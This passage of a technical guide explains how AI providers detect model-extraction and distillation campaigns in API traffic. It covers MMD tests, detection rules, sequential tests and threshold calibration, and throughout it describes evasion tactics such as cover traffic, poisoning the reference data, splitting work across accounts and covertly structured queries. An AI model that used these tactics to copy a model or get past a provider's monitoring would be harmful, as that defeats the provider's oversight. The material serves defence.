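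Random variation in MMD² is roughly inversely proportional to the window size, while the attack's effect is proportional to the square of its share of traffic. If the operator halves that share, the provider therefore needs a window about four times as large to detect the campaign with the same reliability. A window of 1,500 queries with 10% attack traffic contains 150 extraction queries, while a window of 6,000 with 5% contains 300, so the operator collects twice as many answers before the provider can detect the campaign.

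How quickly a window fills depends on the account's traffic. The diluted account A, sending 800,000 requests a day, would fill a window of 6,000 requests in about 11 minutes. An account sending 400 a day would need 15 days, unless the provider can link it to other accounts and pool their requests.

Pooling the wrong accounts, by contrast, dilutes the extraction traffic. If A's operator uses 100 accounts and adds no cover, each account's traffic is pure extraction, but a window drawn from the provider's whole stream may contain hardly any of it. The provider does better to test single accounts and linked groups than to wait for the campaign to show up in the total. It can also separate requests by template or end user before testing them, which removes cover traffic that has a different template or end user.

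Larger windows also make innocent changes easier to detect. In the history example, an attacker who sends 5% of the traffic raises the share of history questions from 50% to 52.5%. Exam season might raise it by the same amount. Both changes give an MMD² of 0.001 whatever the window size, so a test with a large enough window would flag both.

### Attack queries in the reference traffic

The test assumes that the reference traffic contains no attack queries. To see what happens when it does, Liu and colleagues added attack queries to it and set the threshold again.

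| Attack queries in the reference | Clean windows flagged | Windows with 5% attack flagged | Windows with 10% attack flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

These results follow from MMD measuring a difference in either direction. When 5% of the reference is attack traffic, a window with 5% attack traffic matches it and passes. A clean window now differs from the reference by five percentage points, so the test flags it about as often as it flagged the 5% mixture when the reference was clean. In every row, the test flagged 100% of the windows that contained only attack traffic.

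A provider that sees alarms rise sharply on trusted accounts should therefore suspect its reference traffic. Contamination of 1% is more dangerous in one respect, because it halves the detection rate for the most diluted attacks without raising the false positive rate. If the provider automatically adds all recent traffic to its reference, an attacker could contaminate it deliberately by starting slowly. Liu and colleagues recommend starting from a trusted sample, controlling what enters it, and checking it regularly against recent traffic known to be benign.

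### Attackers who choose normal-looking queries

An attacker can select extraction queries that resemble normal ones instead of adding cover traffic. Liu and colleagues tried this with the MeaeQ attack on a film-review classifier. One variant penalised queries that raised MMD, and another chose queries close to those the detector would accept.

| Attack | Detection, 5% attack | Detection, 10% or more | Accuracy of the copy |
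|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.0% | 100% | 76.4% |
| Penalises MMD | 70.0% | 100% | 67.4% |
| Chooses queries near normal traffic | 78.0% | 100% | 67.1% |

The operator gained little and lost nine percentage points of accuracy. That is encouraging for the provider, but the result comes from one attack against a text classifier on one task. The researchers say that a stronger attacker could search a larger pool of queries, or paraphrase them to look more like normal traffic without making them less useful. An operator copying a general chatbot may not face the same trade-off, because many ordinary questions are also good training examples.

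### Legitimate customers who differ from the reference

The false positive rate of 0.3% may not hold for real customers. Liu and colleagues used public datasets instead of customer traffic, and drew both the reference batches and the normal test windows at random from the same dataset. Every normal window therefore had roughly the same mix of subjects as the reference.

A real customer seldom sends a random sample of everyone's requests. Suppose a museum uses the model from the earlier example to run a history quiz. All its requests are about history, so its windows have an MMD² of 0.4, the same as those of the operator who is copying the model's knowledge of history. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging the museum also misses the operator.

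The same problem affects account B, which sorts support tickets. If the reference traffic comes from all customers, B's fixed instruction and narrow subject will make every window look unusual. Similarly, in the experiment's easiest pair, only the attack questions came in a template, so the detector may have been recognising the template. Many legitimate applications also put their users' questions in a template.

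As with volume, a provider can keep separate reference traffic for each kind of customer. To set the threshold, it should compare each customer's traffic with the reference, rather than batches drawn at random from all customers' traffic. Differences between honest customers will raise the threshold, probably by a lot, and detection rates will fall below those in the experiment.

Comparing an account with its own past is suited to detecting stolen keys, but it misses account A if A has been copying the model since its first day, and it can't show that a new customer in an unusual field is legitimate. Pal and colleagues suggest that when staff find an alarm to be false, the provider can add that customer's queries to the data that defines normal use. If the staff are wrong, this adds an abuser's queries to that data.

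Liu and colleagues also note that they tested stored queries rather than live traffic, and did not cover multi-turn conversations, tool use, or the full range of languages and subjects. The long histories that coding agents resend may dominate the embedding.

### A theoretical limit

Some extraction attacks evade every efficient test that uses only the queries. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) studies defences that try to detect extraction from the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defence is *complete* if honest clients can use the model freely, and *sound* if it catches attackers and stops them from reverse engineering the model.

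Karchmer proves that, if a certain cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient defence that satisfies a basic form of completeness can also be sound for models that polynomial-size decision trees can compute. The size of such a tree grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of inputs. The result covers PRADA, MMD and any future test of the same general kind that a computer can run in a reasonable time.

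The assumption concerns a puzzle called *learning parity with noise*. Someone picks a secret set of positions in a string of bits, say the first and third. For each random string, they reveal whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. For 1011 the answer is even, because both positions hold a one. If all the answers are correct, anyone can find the secret positions by solving linear equations. If a random fraction of the answers is wrong, nobody knows a fast method for long strings. The theorem relies on a strong version of the assumption, in which the puzzle stays hard even for algorithms that run for much longer than polynomial time.

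Attackers can exploit this difficulty to hide their purpose. The proof builds on *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021), which was meant to let a scientist run experiments through an untrusted intermediary, for example in drug design, without revealing what they were studying. Roughly speaking, the learner uses a secret to choose queries with a hidden structure. To an observer without the secret, the queries look random, just as a well-encrypted message looks like random characters. The learner can use the structure to work out the function from the answers. In Karchmer's attacks, the attacker chooses all the queries in advance and doesn't need to know how the defence works.

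The theorem shows that some models can't be protected this way, but it doesn't show that every model is equally exposed or provide a practical attack on a language model. Whether an attacker can hide queries among honest ones also depends on what honest queries look like. Karchmer extends the method to some inputs with independent features, but only for functions that depend on very few of those features, and the words in a prompt are far from independent.

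The same framework gives a more hopeful result for models that are hard to learn from honest-looking queries. If a defence forces every client to send such queries, an attacker can't learn the model from the answers. Language models are unlikely to be that hard to learn in practice, because ordinary prompts and their answers make useful training data. If Moonshot forwarded its own users' questions to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, it didn't need cryptography to make those queries look honest.

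## Combining the signals into a detection rule

Among the five invented accounts, a first rule that looks for high volume and low variety flags only C, the legitimate evaluator. The rule flags every account with at least 5,000 requests in a day and an exact distinct ratio of at most 0.2. It misses A, which copies a language model, because A's ratio is 0.99.

### Adding one condition at a time

If the rule uses a template ratio of at most 0.001 instead of the exact distinct ratio, it flags A but also flags B, the ticket sorter. Adding a requirement that grid fill be at least 0.5 excludes B, because its tickets are free text.

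| Account | Requests | Exact distinct ratio | Template ratio | Grid fill | Volume + exact ratio | Volume + template ratio | Volume + template ratio + grid fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | 0.99 | 0.000025 | 0.99 | | Flagged | Flagged |
| B | 40,000 | 0.95 | 0.000025 | 0.033 | | Flagged | |
| C | 8,000 | 0.125 | 0.0006 | 1.0 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| D | 600 | 0.95 | 0.5 | Grids too small | | | |
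| E | 20,000 | 1.0 | None | None | | | |

The template condition is very easy to evade in this form. If A's operator adds 40 unrelated questions a day, the log contains 41 templates in 40,040 requests and the ratio rises just above 0.001. The provider can prevent this by counting only the *main templates*, the smallest set that covers 90% of the requests. A would still have only one main template after adding the 40 questions, and its operator would have to add about 4,500 a day to evade the condition.

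How soon the rule flags A depends on the order of its requests. If A spreads them evenly over the day, it reaches 5,000 requests after three hours. A program that works through the lists in order has used only some of the values in one slot by then, so its grid fill is already above 0.8. If the program shuffles the prompts first, the fill doesn't reach 0.5 until noon.

### Telling A from C

The provider can't tell A from C by their volume, templates or grid, so it has to look at other evidence. The accounts and the details below are invented.

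| Clue | Account A | Account C | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account age | 6 days | 14 months | Honest customers are new once, and a stolen key can belong to an old account |
| Stated purpose | "Education app" | Model evaluation at a university | Anyone can type anything |
| Known benchmark prompts | None | 950 of 1,000 | Some distillers also use public datasets |
| Links to other accounts | Shares a card with two banned accounts | None | Cards can be stolen |
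| Reasoning or full probabilities | Asks for reasoning in 12 of 40 tasks | Asks for probabilities | Both have ordinary uses |

If the provider looks only at whether an account requests probabilities, the last clue wrongly makes C look more suspicious than A, because C needs probabilities to score multiple-choice questions and A needs only text.

A provider can also ask the customer for better evidence. Anthropic says it can require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and that it bans accounts that fail. A university laboratory should find the check easier to pass than an operator who opened the account under a false name.

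### Two patterns outside the grid

Extraction does not always produce a grid. In the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, every request carried a fixed prompt, but the tasks included software engineering and long projects for agents. If the text of those tasks varied as much as coding requests usually do, the traffic had one template and a nearly empty grid, like B's. The rule above would then miss the largest distillation campaign Anthropic has reported.

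Looking for the fixed prompt would catch that campaign but not the preparation for another one. According to Anthropic, one AI developer sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning, and then used the successful techniques in a larger attack. Because each technique was different, the template ratio could be close to 1. The requests had only their aim in common, so the provider needs a classifier that recognises attempts to obtain hidden reasoning however they are worded. Anthropic says it has built such detection. The classifier has to distinguish these attempts from ordinary requests to explain an answer, which many legitimate customers routinely send.

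Account E also needs its own branch, which combines clusters of near-duplicates with Lee and colleagues' test for drift in the classifier's probabilities. Within each of E's rounds, the 500 altered copies are independent of one another, so the probabilities vary without a trend. They drift only when E uses the answers to choose a new picture. The cluster therefore has to span several rounds, so the provider has to allow a fairly large distance between near-duplicates. At E's pace, the second round begins after 36 minutes.

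This branch should not require 5,000 requests, since some searches for a fooling input finish much sooner.

### The rule

The complete rule applies the same checks to single accounts and then to linked groups. Its numbers suit the invented accounts, so a real provider would have to set its own.

```
check(one day of traffic):

    main templates = fewest templates that cover 90% of text requests

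    if requests >= 5,000
       and main templates / requests <= 0.001
       and grid fill >= 0.5, on a grid of at least 1,000 combinations:
           flag "possible extraction"

    if at least 1,000 requests try to obtain hidden reasoning:
           flag "possible extraction of reasoning"

    if at least 50 images form a cluster of near-duplicates
       and the classifier's probabilities drift within the cluster:
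           flag "possible search for a fooling input"

first, for each account:       check(its own traffic)
then, for each linked group:   check(the pooled traffic of its members)

for each flag:
    collect account age, stated purpose, benchmark prompts and links
    send everything to a reviewer
```

The account stage flags A, C and E. If A's operator splits the work among 100 accounts, the account stage flags none of them, but the group stage flags them together if the provider has linked them. The group stage should also flag the lecturer's class of 500 students described earlier.

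The provider needs both stages because pooling accounts can also hide abuse. Suppose one of a reseller's accounts serves a distiller and the rest serve thousands of ordinary users. The group has far too many templates to meet the template condition, but the distiller's account meets it on its own.

The checks can also tolerate more false positives if flags go to a reviewer. Anthropic describes a similar arrangement in its defences against jailbreaks, where a lightweight classifier examines every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more compute. Anthropic can accept more false positives from the first classifier because it escalates exchanges rather than refusing them. The rule here can save computing time in the same way by counting requests first and looking for templates and grids only in accounts with enough requests.

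### From a few accounts to the whole group

The group stage works only if the provider finds enough of the group's accounts. If it links 31 of A's 100 accounts, the pooled traffic is 12,400 requests and the grid fill is about 0.31, below the limit of 0.5.

Khilar's detector for similar subjects found only 12% to 31% of a simulated campaign's accounts, but 94% to 100% of the accounts in the groups it flagged belonged to the campaign. A provider can use such a partial list as a starting point. When Khilar began with 30% of a campaign's accounts, which is within the detector's range, and searched for others whose subjects shifted in the same direction, the search found 96% to 100% of them. However, Khilar chose the thresholds using the test data and supplied the size of the campaign, which is help a search would not usually have.

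Request timing gives another way to extend the list. Many campaigns run a fixed number of programs, each of which waits for one answer before sending the next request, possibly on another key. When one key goes idle, another soon becomes busy, whereas unrelated customers start and stop independently. Khilar used this difference to rank all the accounts on a service by their likely connection to a few known members of a campaign. Given 20% of the campaign's keys and up to 20 minutes of traffic, the method ranked a random campaign key above a random unrelated key 92% to 100% of the time for several common ways of distributing requests.

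A provider can directly test a suspected link between two API keys by delaying the ends of some answers on the first key by a fraction of a second, picking those answers at random and in secret. If one program uses both keys, each delay also delays its next request on the second key, but the delays don't affect when an unrelated customer sends requests.

An operator can escape the timing tests by giving each program its own key. Khilar found that this doesn't reduce throughput when the provider's usage limits are loose, but reduces it to 55–61% when the limits are tight and the operator can run few programs at once. The tests also can't distinguish a campaign from a company that shares one queue of jobs among several of its own keys, so after using them to extend a group, the provider has to rerun the other checks on the group's pooled traffic.

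### Three ways to combine findings

**Requiring every condition** makes a rule easy to explain to a reviewer or an angry customer. It also keeps false alarms down, since an innocent account is flagged only if it meets all the conditions by chance. But each condition gives abusers another way to avoid detection. If three conditions each catch 90% of abusers and fail independently, the rule catches only about 73%. The rule also treats a grid fill of 0.49 the same as a fill of 0.01.

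**A weighted score** lets strong evidence from one signal make up for weak evidence from another. Suppose a provider adds one point if an account sent at least 5,000 requests, one if its template ratio is low, two if it shares a card with a banned account, and three times its grid fill. The provider subtracts two points if the account used mostly known benchmark prompts, then flags accounts that score 4 or more.

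| Points for | A | 40 linked accounts out of A's 100 | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Low template ratio | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grid fill × 3 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Card shared with a banned account | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly benchmark prompts | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | 7.0 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

The score flags the 40 linked accounts, which the rule with strict conditions misses, and it clears C. However, an operator who takes prompts from a public dataset and pays with a fresh card also scores 3.0. The point values are guesses, and the method has no basis for making a shared card worth two points rather than four.

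**Multiplying likelihood ratios** gives the points a meaning. A *likelihood ratio* is the share of abusive accounts that show a finding divided by the share of legitimate accounts that show it. These shares are invented:

- high volume: 60% of abusive accounts and 3% of legitimate ones, a ratio of 20
- few templates: 80% and 8%, a ratio of 10
- full grid: 50% and 1%, a ratio of 50

The provider multiplies the three ratios by the prior odds, which are the odds of abuse before it looked at the traffic, as it did with the evidence for linked accounts. The ratios multiply to 20 × 10 × 50 = 10,000. If one account in 10,000 is abusive, the prior odds are about 1 to 10,000. Abuse is then so rare that even an account with all three signals has only about even odds of being abusive.

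The absence of a signal also affects the estimate. Half of the abusive accounts and 99% of the legitimate ones have no full grid, so the ratio for having no full grid is 0.5 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.5. B has high volume and few templates but no full grid, so the product of its ratios is about 100 and the chance of abuse is about 1%.

Multiplying the ratios is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so this method is also a weighted score, with points that come from measured frequencies.

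### When two findings are partly the same finding

Even odds of abuse is too high an estimate for an account with all three findings. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the findings are independent among abusive accounts and also among legitimate ones. Few templates and a full grid are not independent, because a large grid can only arise when many requests share a template.

Suppose every account with a full grid also has few templates. The shares above then produce this table:

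| Finding | Abusive accounts | Legitimate accounts | Correct ratio | Ratio from multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 92% | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Few templates only | 30% | 7% | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Both | 50% | 1% | 50 | 500 |

A full grid already implies that the account has few templates, so the extra factor of 10 counts the same evidence twice. Without it, the three findings give 20 × 50 = 1,000, and the odds of abuse are 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%.

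Volume probably overlaps with the grid as well, because a customer who runs through thousands of combinations is likely to send many requests for that reason alone. If 15% of legitimate accounts with full grids have high volume, compared with 3% of all legitimate accounts, and the share among abusive accounts stays at 60%, the ratio for volume drops from 20 to 4. The odds of abuse are then 4 × 50 = 200 to 10,000, or 1 to 50. A reviewer who expected one abuser in every two flagged accounts would find about one in every 50.

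A model fitted to labelled cases can correct for the overlap. The provider collects past accounts that reviewers have judged abusive or legitimate, records which findings each account showed, and fits a logistic regression that predicts the probability of abuse. Because the regression fits all the weights together, two findings that nearly always occur together get a combined weight that reflects the evidence the pair provides. For templates and grids, the model has a constant and two weights to match the three rows of the table, so with enough cases it would reproduce the correct ratios, including 50 for both findings. When volume interacts with the other two, the provider may need to add a separate weight for the combination.

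Liu and colleagues note that defenders typically have plenty of past benign traffic but no labelled examples of attacks. Any examples a provider does have come mostly from accounts its earlier rules caught, so the model learns to recognise similar abuse and may give little weight to evidence of kinds nobody has confirmed yet. The model's constant also needs correcting if abuse is rarer in practice than in the training data. For example, a model fitted to 500 abusive and 500 legitimate accounts starts from even odds, so before using it where one account in 10,000 is abusive, the provider has to subtract the natural logarithm of 10,000, about 9.2, from the constant.

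A provider with very few confirmed cases can still measure the ratio's denominator by counting how many accounts in its reference traffic show all three findings together. This doesn't require assuming that the findings are independent. If one in 100 accounts shows all three, the ratio can't be above 100, no matter how common the combination is among abusers.

### Adding evidence until the case is clear

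The rule so far judges each day separately. Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, published in 1945, combines evidence across days. The provider starts with a product of 1 and multiplies it by each day's likelihood ratio. The provider raises an alarm if the product reaches an upper bound, clears the account if the product falls to a lower bound, and otherwise keeps monitoring.

The bounds follow from the errors that the provider will accept. If α is the chance of flagging a legitimate account and β is the chance of clearing an abusive one, the bounds are approximately

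upper = (1 − β) ÷ α and lower = β ÷ (1 − α)

With α = 1% and β = 10%, they are 90 and 0.10.

Suppose an abusive account shows a full grid on half of its days and a legitimate account does so on a tenth of its days. A day with a full grid has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5, and a day without one has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.56.

| Day | Full grid? | Ratio for the day | Running product | Decision |
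|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 5 | 5 | Keep watching |
| 2 | No | 0.56 | 2.8 | Keep watching |
| 3 | Yes | 5 | 14 | Keep watching |
| 4 | Yes | 5 | 69 | Keep watching |
| 5 | Yes | 5 | 347 | Alarm |

An account that shows no grid reaches the lower bound after four days and is cleared. An operator could behave normally for those four days and then start probing, so the provider has to restart the test after clearing an account. The CUSUM test for volume restarts in much the same way, because its total never drops below zero.

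Wald's test treats each day's findings as new evidence. If Account C ran the same evaluation every day for a week, the product would reach 5, then 25, then 125, and C would trigger the alarm on day 3, even though days 2 and 3 only repeated the finding that C runs a parameter sweep. This is the same problem of correlated findings, but across days. A provider can reduce it by counting a template's grid only on the first day it appears, or by estimating the ratios from whole weeks of past accounts' activity.

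If each new account starts with a running product of 1, an operator can shed the evidence against it by switching accounts. According to Anthropic's September report, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000. The provider should therefore keep the running product for the linked group and let replacement accounts inherit it. This requires care when operators share a proxy network, because one operator's record could pass to another. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

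Cover traffic delays detection but doesn't prevent it as long as some difference from normal traffic remains. Khilar states the standard result that the best sequential test needs about ln(1/α) ÷ D periods on average to detect a continuing campaign, where D is the average log-likelihood ratio per period during the campaign. In the example, D is 0.51 per day, so at an α of 1% detection takes nine days on average. If the operator reduces D to a quarter of that, it takes 36 days.

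Waiting also lets a campaign gain more from the answers it collects. Khilar measured this gain by training a small model on the answers collected by the time of detection. One detector, applied as a fresh test each week, caught campaigns based on a public maths dataset in the first week, when the answers were enough to raise the small model's score on a maths test by 8.8 percentage points. A sequential version caught the same campaigns in the third week, when the gain was 12.7 points.

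The weekly test's drawback is that false alarms accumulate. In a quarter of runs without any campaign, it raised at least one within 16 weeks. The sequential version keeps the chance of any false alarm at 1%, however long the provider watches. When half of each account's prompts were ordinary, the sequential version took 15 weeks to catch the campaigns in the development data, and neither version caught them within 16 weeks in the data Khilar held back for a final test. Another of Khilar's detectors caught such mixed campaigns in the first or second week, but Khilar did not test a sequential version of it.

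### Published tests of combined rules

Liu and colleagues, Khilar and Anthropic have each published part of what a provider would need for such a rule, but none reports error rates for volume, input variety and grid structure used together. Liu and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 0.3% using only the text of queries. They name timestamps, account metadata and rate limits as further evidence for real deployments but did not use them.

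Khilar comes closer with a test that looks for unusual volumes of queries on particular subjects. On the held-back data, it caught campaigns based on the maths dataset in 61% of weeks and raised false alarms in 1.5%. When Khilar used all of each week's active accounts instead of smaller samples, detection rose to 84% and false alarms to 11.3%.

The same study tried Fraudar, a fraud-detection algorithm that looks for suspiciously dense groups of accounts. It caught the simulated campaigns in at most 1% of weeks and raised false alarms in 2.9%. Monitors that judged each account separately did no better, partly because Khilar gave every campaign account an ordinary volume of requests. The detector based on similar subjects caught the maths campaigns in 86% of the held-back weeks, with false alarms in 1.8%. But campaign accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in these experiments. When they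 made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably without too many false alarms. A large provider should expect a share far below 2.5%.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates, on early evidence from real traffic, that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists the methods as controls on moving reasoning data between accounts, a two-stage classifier, account bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries. The estimate combines their effects, so it doesn't show how much the classifier contributed. The classifier's reported false positive rate of less than 0.1% is also hard to compare with the other figures, because The Straits Times and The Tribune don't specify whether it applies to requests,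 accounts or campaigns.

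## Setting thresholds and keeping false alarms tolerable

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of them abusive, and a rule that flags 90% of the abusive accounts and 0.3% of the legitimate ones. The rule flags 90 abusive accounts and about 3,000 legitimate ones, so its precision is 90 ÷ 3,090, or about 2.9%.

| False positive rate | Abusive accounts flagged | Legitimate accounts flagged | Precision |
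|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 90 | 3,000 | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.009% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

If a reviewer needs 20 minutes per account, reviewing the flags in the first row takes 1,030 hours, or about 26 working weeks. Only one in 34 flagged accounts is abusive, so a tired reviewer may start clearing cases without looking closely.

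Raising the detection rate barely improves precision. If the rule caught all 100 abusers, its precision would rise only from 2.9% to 3.2%, whereas cutting the false positive rate by two thirds would nearly triple its precision.

The provider can also apply the rule only where abuse is more common. Suppose 50,000 of the accounts are new, and 60 of the 100 abusers are among them. Applied only to new accounts, the same rule flags 54 abusers and 150 legitimate customers, a precision of 26%, but it misses the 40 abusers with older accounts. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a restriction introduced first on new accounts because they show the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse.

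### Testing the same customers every day

A rule that runs daily gives each customer a new chance of a false alarm every day. If the days are independent, a rate of 0.3% per day becomes

1 − (1 − 0.003)³⁰ = 8.6%

over 30 days. Among a million accounts, about 86,000 legitimate customers would get at least one false alarm in a month.

In practice, false alarms are seldom independent. Account C, the invented evaluator, triggers the rule every time it repeats its parameter sweep. In the extreme case, the rule flags the same 3,000 customers every day and never flags the other 997,000. The provider gets about 90,000 false alarms a month whether they are concentrated like this or spread across all customers, but the two cases need different remedies.

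For customers like C, the provider can record that a reviewer has cleared a particular template and stop flagging it. The clearance should lapse if the volume, the template or the account's links change. Otherwise, an operator could get a harmless project cleared and then start extracting. For false alarms that occur at random, the provider can lower the daily rate to 0.01%, so that about 0.3% of legitimate customers are flagged over a month. Alternatively, it can wait for a second flagged day within 30 days. If false alarms are independent from day to day, 0.4% of legitimate customers would reach two, but the wait gives an abuser more time.

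Adding checks raises the chance of a false alarm, just as adding days does. The rule in the previous section applies three checks to each account and then to each linked group. If every check had a false positive rate of 0.3% a day, the six checks that cover an account in a linked group could have a combined rate of up to 1.8% a day.

### Rates per request, window, account or group

To see how much the choice of unit matters, suppose the million accounts send 100 million requests a day, nearly all legitimate, and the provider has linked some accounts into 20,000 groups. The table applies a 0.1% rate to each unit.

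| Unit | Cases a day | False alarms a day | What one false alarm can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 100,000,000 | 100,000 | One answer |
| Window of 1,500 requests | About 67,000 | About 67 | Depends on whose requests fill the window |
| Account over one day | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | One customer's access |
| Linked group over one day | 20,000 | 20 | Access for everyone in the group |

The last row has the fewest false alarms, but a single one could cut off the lecturer's 500 students.

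Counting by window also shifts false alarms onto the heaviest users. In 30 days, account D, the software developer, fills 12 windows of 1,500 requests, and account B, the ticket sorter, fills 800. If each window has an independent 0.3% chance of a false alarm, D has a 3.5% chance of at least one in that time and B has a 91% chance.

The true positive rate also depends on the unit. The three campaigns that Anthropic reported in February used about 24,000 accounts. A rule that caught every account in two of those campaigns and none in the third would have a true positive rate of 67% by campaign. Its rate by account could be much higher or lower, depending on how many accounts the missed campaign had.

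### Setting a threshold from legitimate traffic

The provider can calibrate a threshold in five steps:

1. Split the reference traffic into three parts by customer, keeping all of a customer's requests together. Use the first part to build the baselines.
2. Compute a score for every case in the second part, with the same unit and window that the live rule will use.
3. Sort the scores within each customer tier and set the threshold near the top of the list.
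4. Apply the threshold to the third part, preferably with traffic from later weeks, and count the false alarms.
5. Run the rule on live traffic for a few weeks without acting on its flags.

Splitting by request instead of by customer would make the test too easy. B's tickets would appear in all three parts, so the provider would be checking the rule on traffic almost identical to the traffic used to set it.

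For a target rate of 0.1%, the threshold in step 3 is roughly the 99.9th percentile of the scores. *Conformal calibration* makes this exact without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. If a new legitimate account comes from the same population as n reference accounts, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 possible positions among theirs. To flag at most a share α of such accounts, the provider uses the score in position

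k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

counting from the lowest. With 9,999 reference accounts and an α of 0.1%, k is 9,990, so nine reference scores lie above the threshold. A new account exceeds the threshold only if it lands in one of the top 10 of 10,000 positions, which has a chance of 0.1%. That figure is an average over many possible reference samples, and the threshold from any one sample may do somewhat better or worse.

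Small tiers have too few customers to set a threshold for such a low rate. In a tier with 400 reference customers, even if the threshold is set at the highest score, a new customer has a 1 in 401 (0.25%) chance of exceeding it. The provider can merge similar tiers, or have a person review that tier's flags instead of acting on them automatically.

A single threshold for all tiers would avoid the shortage of data but could concentrate false alarms in one tier. For example, a rule with an overall false-alarm rate of 0.1% could wrongly flag none of 990,000 individual customers but 10% of 10,000 bulk-processing customers, whose business the provider most needs to keep.

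Abusers in the reference traffic can raise the threshold, which is the tenth-highest of the 9,999 reference scores. If one operator owned the 12 highest-scoring accounts, the rule would flag only nine of them and treat the other three as normal. Contamination of about 0.12% is enough to do this, far less than the 1% that weakened the discrepancy detector, whose threshold used a less extreme percentile.

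The provider should therefore have staff review the highest-scoring reference accounts before it sets the threshold, and remove only the abusive ones. Legitimate customers such as C also have high scores, and removing them would make the threshold too low.

### How many cases it takes to verify a low rate

If a rule raises no false alarms in a test on 3,000 independent legitimate cases, we can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is no higher than about 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance of seeing no false alarms would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. With n cases and no false alarms, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3 ÷ n.

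| Upper bound wanted (95% confidence) | Cases needed with no false alarms | Cases needed with one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.009% | 33,000 | 53,000 |

The last row is the rate that gives even odds in the opening example. If one account in 10,000 is abusive, a sample that large will contain about three abusive accounts that nobody has noticed. A good rule should flag them, so the provider has to investigate every alarm in the sample before counting it as false.

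The cases also have to be independent, and 3,000 windows from 100 customers are not. One unusual customer will produce many windows that are unusual in the same way, and a test that happens to include no unusual customers reveals little about the next hundred. The published 0.3% for the discrepancy detector comes from about 2,100 windows that the researchers drew repeatedly from the same sets of queries. Even if the windows had been independent and produced no false alarms, 2,100 of them would only have shown that the rate was below about 0.14%.

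### When normal traffic changes

A correct threshold becomes wrong when legitimate customers change how they use the service, which can happen overnight after a model launch. The section on volume described an individual tier in which the typical distance from the median was a factor of two. If every customer in that tier doubled their requests after a launch, each score would rise by 0.67. With bell-shaped scores and a threshold at the 99.9th percentile, the false positive rate would rise from 0.1% to about 0.8%. A provider with a million such accounts would have about 8,000 false alarms a day instead of 1,000.

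Changes to the API can also cause false alarms. Preserved thinking, a measure against distillation, makes the API return an error when a customer edits the conversation that led to an earlier piece of Claude's reasoning. Customers can avoid the error by having the API drop that reasoning, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase output tokens. An honest customer's output could therefore jump, and a rule based on output tokens might wrongly flag the jump as extraction.

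A provider can detect drift by tracking the share of accounts flagged in each tier. If alarms rise across a whole tier on launch day, the threshold is probably out of date, but if they rise only among accounts that share a template or payment card, abuse is more likely. Launches attract abusers too, as the MiniMax campaign showed, so switching the rule off during launch week would be risky. The provider can keep it running and have a person review every flag until there is enough new data to set a new threshold.

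If an abuse campaign began on launch day, recalibrating on the most recent traffic could add its queries to the reference data. Comparing scores with those of a fixed panel of customers the provider knows well can help reveal this. If scores have risen in the rest of the tier but not in the panel, the provider should look for abuse before raising the threshold.

### Looking for the abuse that the rule missed

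Reviewing only flagged accounts lets the provider estimate precision but not how much abuse it misses. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged accounts gives only a rough upper limit on missed abuse. If a sample of 3,000 contains no abuse, abusers probably make up less than 0.1% of unflagged accounts. In a service with a million accounts, that could still mean nearly 1,000 missed abusers, ten times as many as in the opening example.

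The provider learns more from each review if most of the sampled accounts are just below the threshold or have one strong signal, such as a full grid at low volume. The sample should also include some accounts chosen at random, because otherwise it would never include abusers who show no suspicious signals. If the provider records each account's chance of selection, it can give more weight to accounts that were less likely to be selected and estimate the total number of abusive accounts.

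Staff can also run simulated campaigns from ordinary-looking accounts. If the rule catches 27 out of 30, its estimated true positive rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 98%. The estimate applies only to attacks like those the staff thought of.

### Matching the response to the evidence

A response is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes. If the flagged accounts include 90 abusers and 3,000 legitimate customers, applying a response to all of them is worthwhile only if the harm to each legitimate customer is less than 3% of the harm prevented by stopping one abuser. Logging the flag passes that test, but banning the account almost certainly doesn't.

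| Response | Evidence it needs | Harm to an honest customer | What the operator notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the flag | One signal | None | Nothing |
| Human review | Several signals together | Staff may read private prompts | Nothing |
| Identity verification | Suspicion that remains after review | Delay, and documents to hand over | A request for proof |
| Slower service | Abuse more likely than not | Work finishes late | Longer waits |
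| Withheld detail | Abuse more likely than not, with a clear target | Loss of probabilities or visible reasoning | Missing information |
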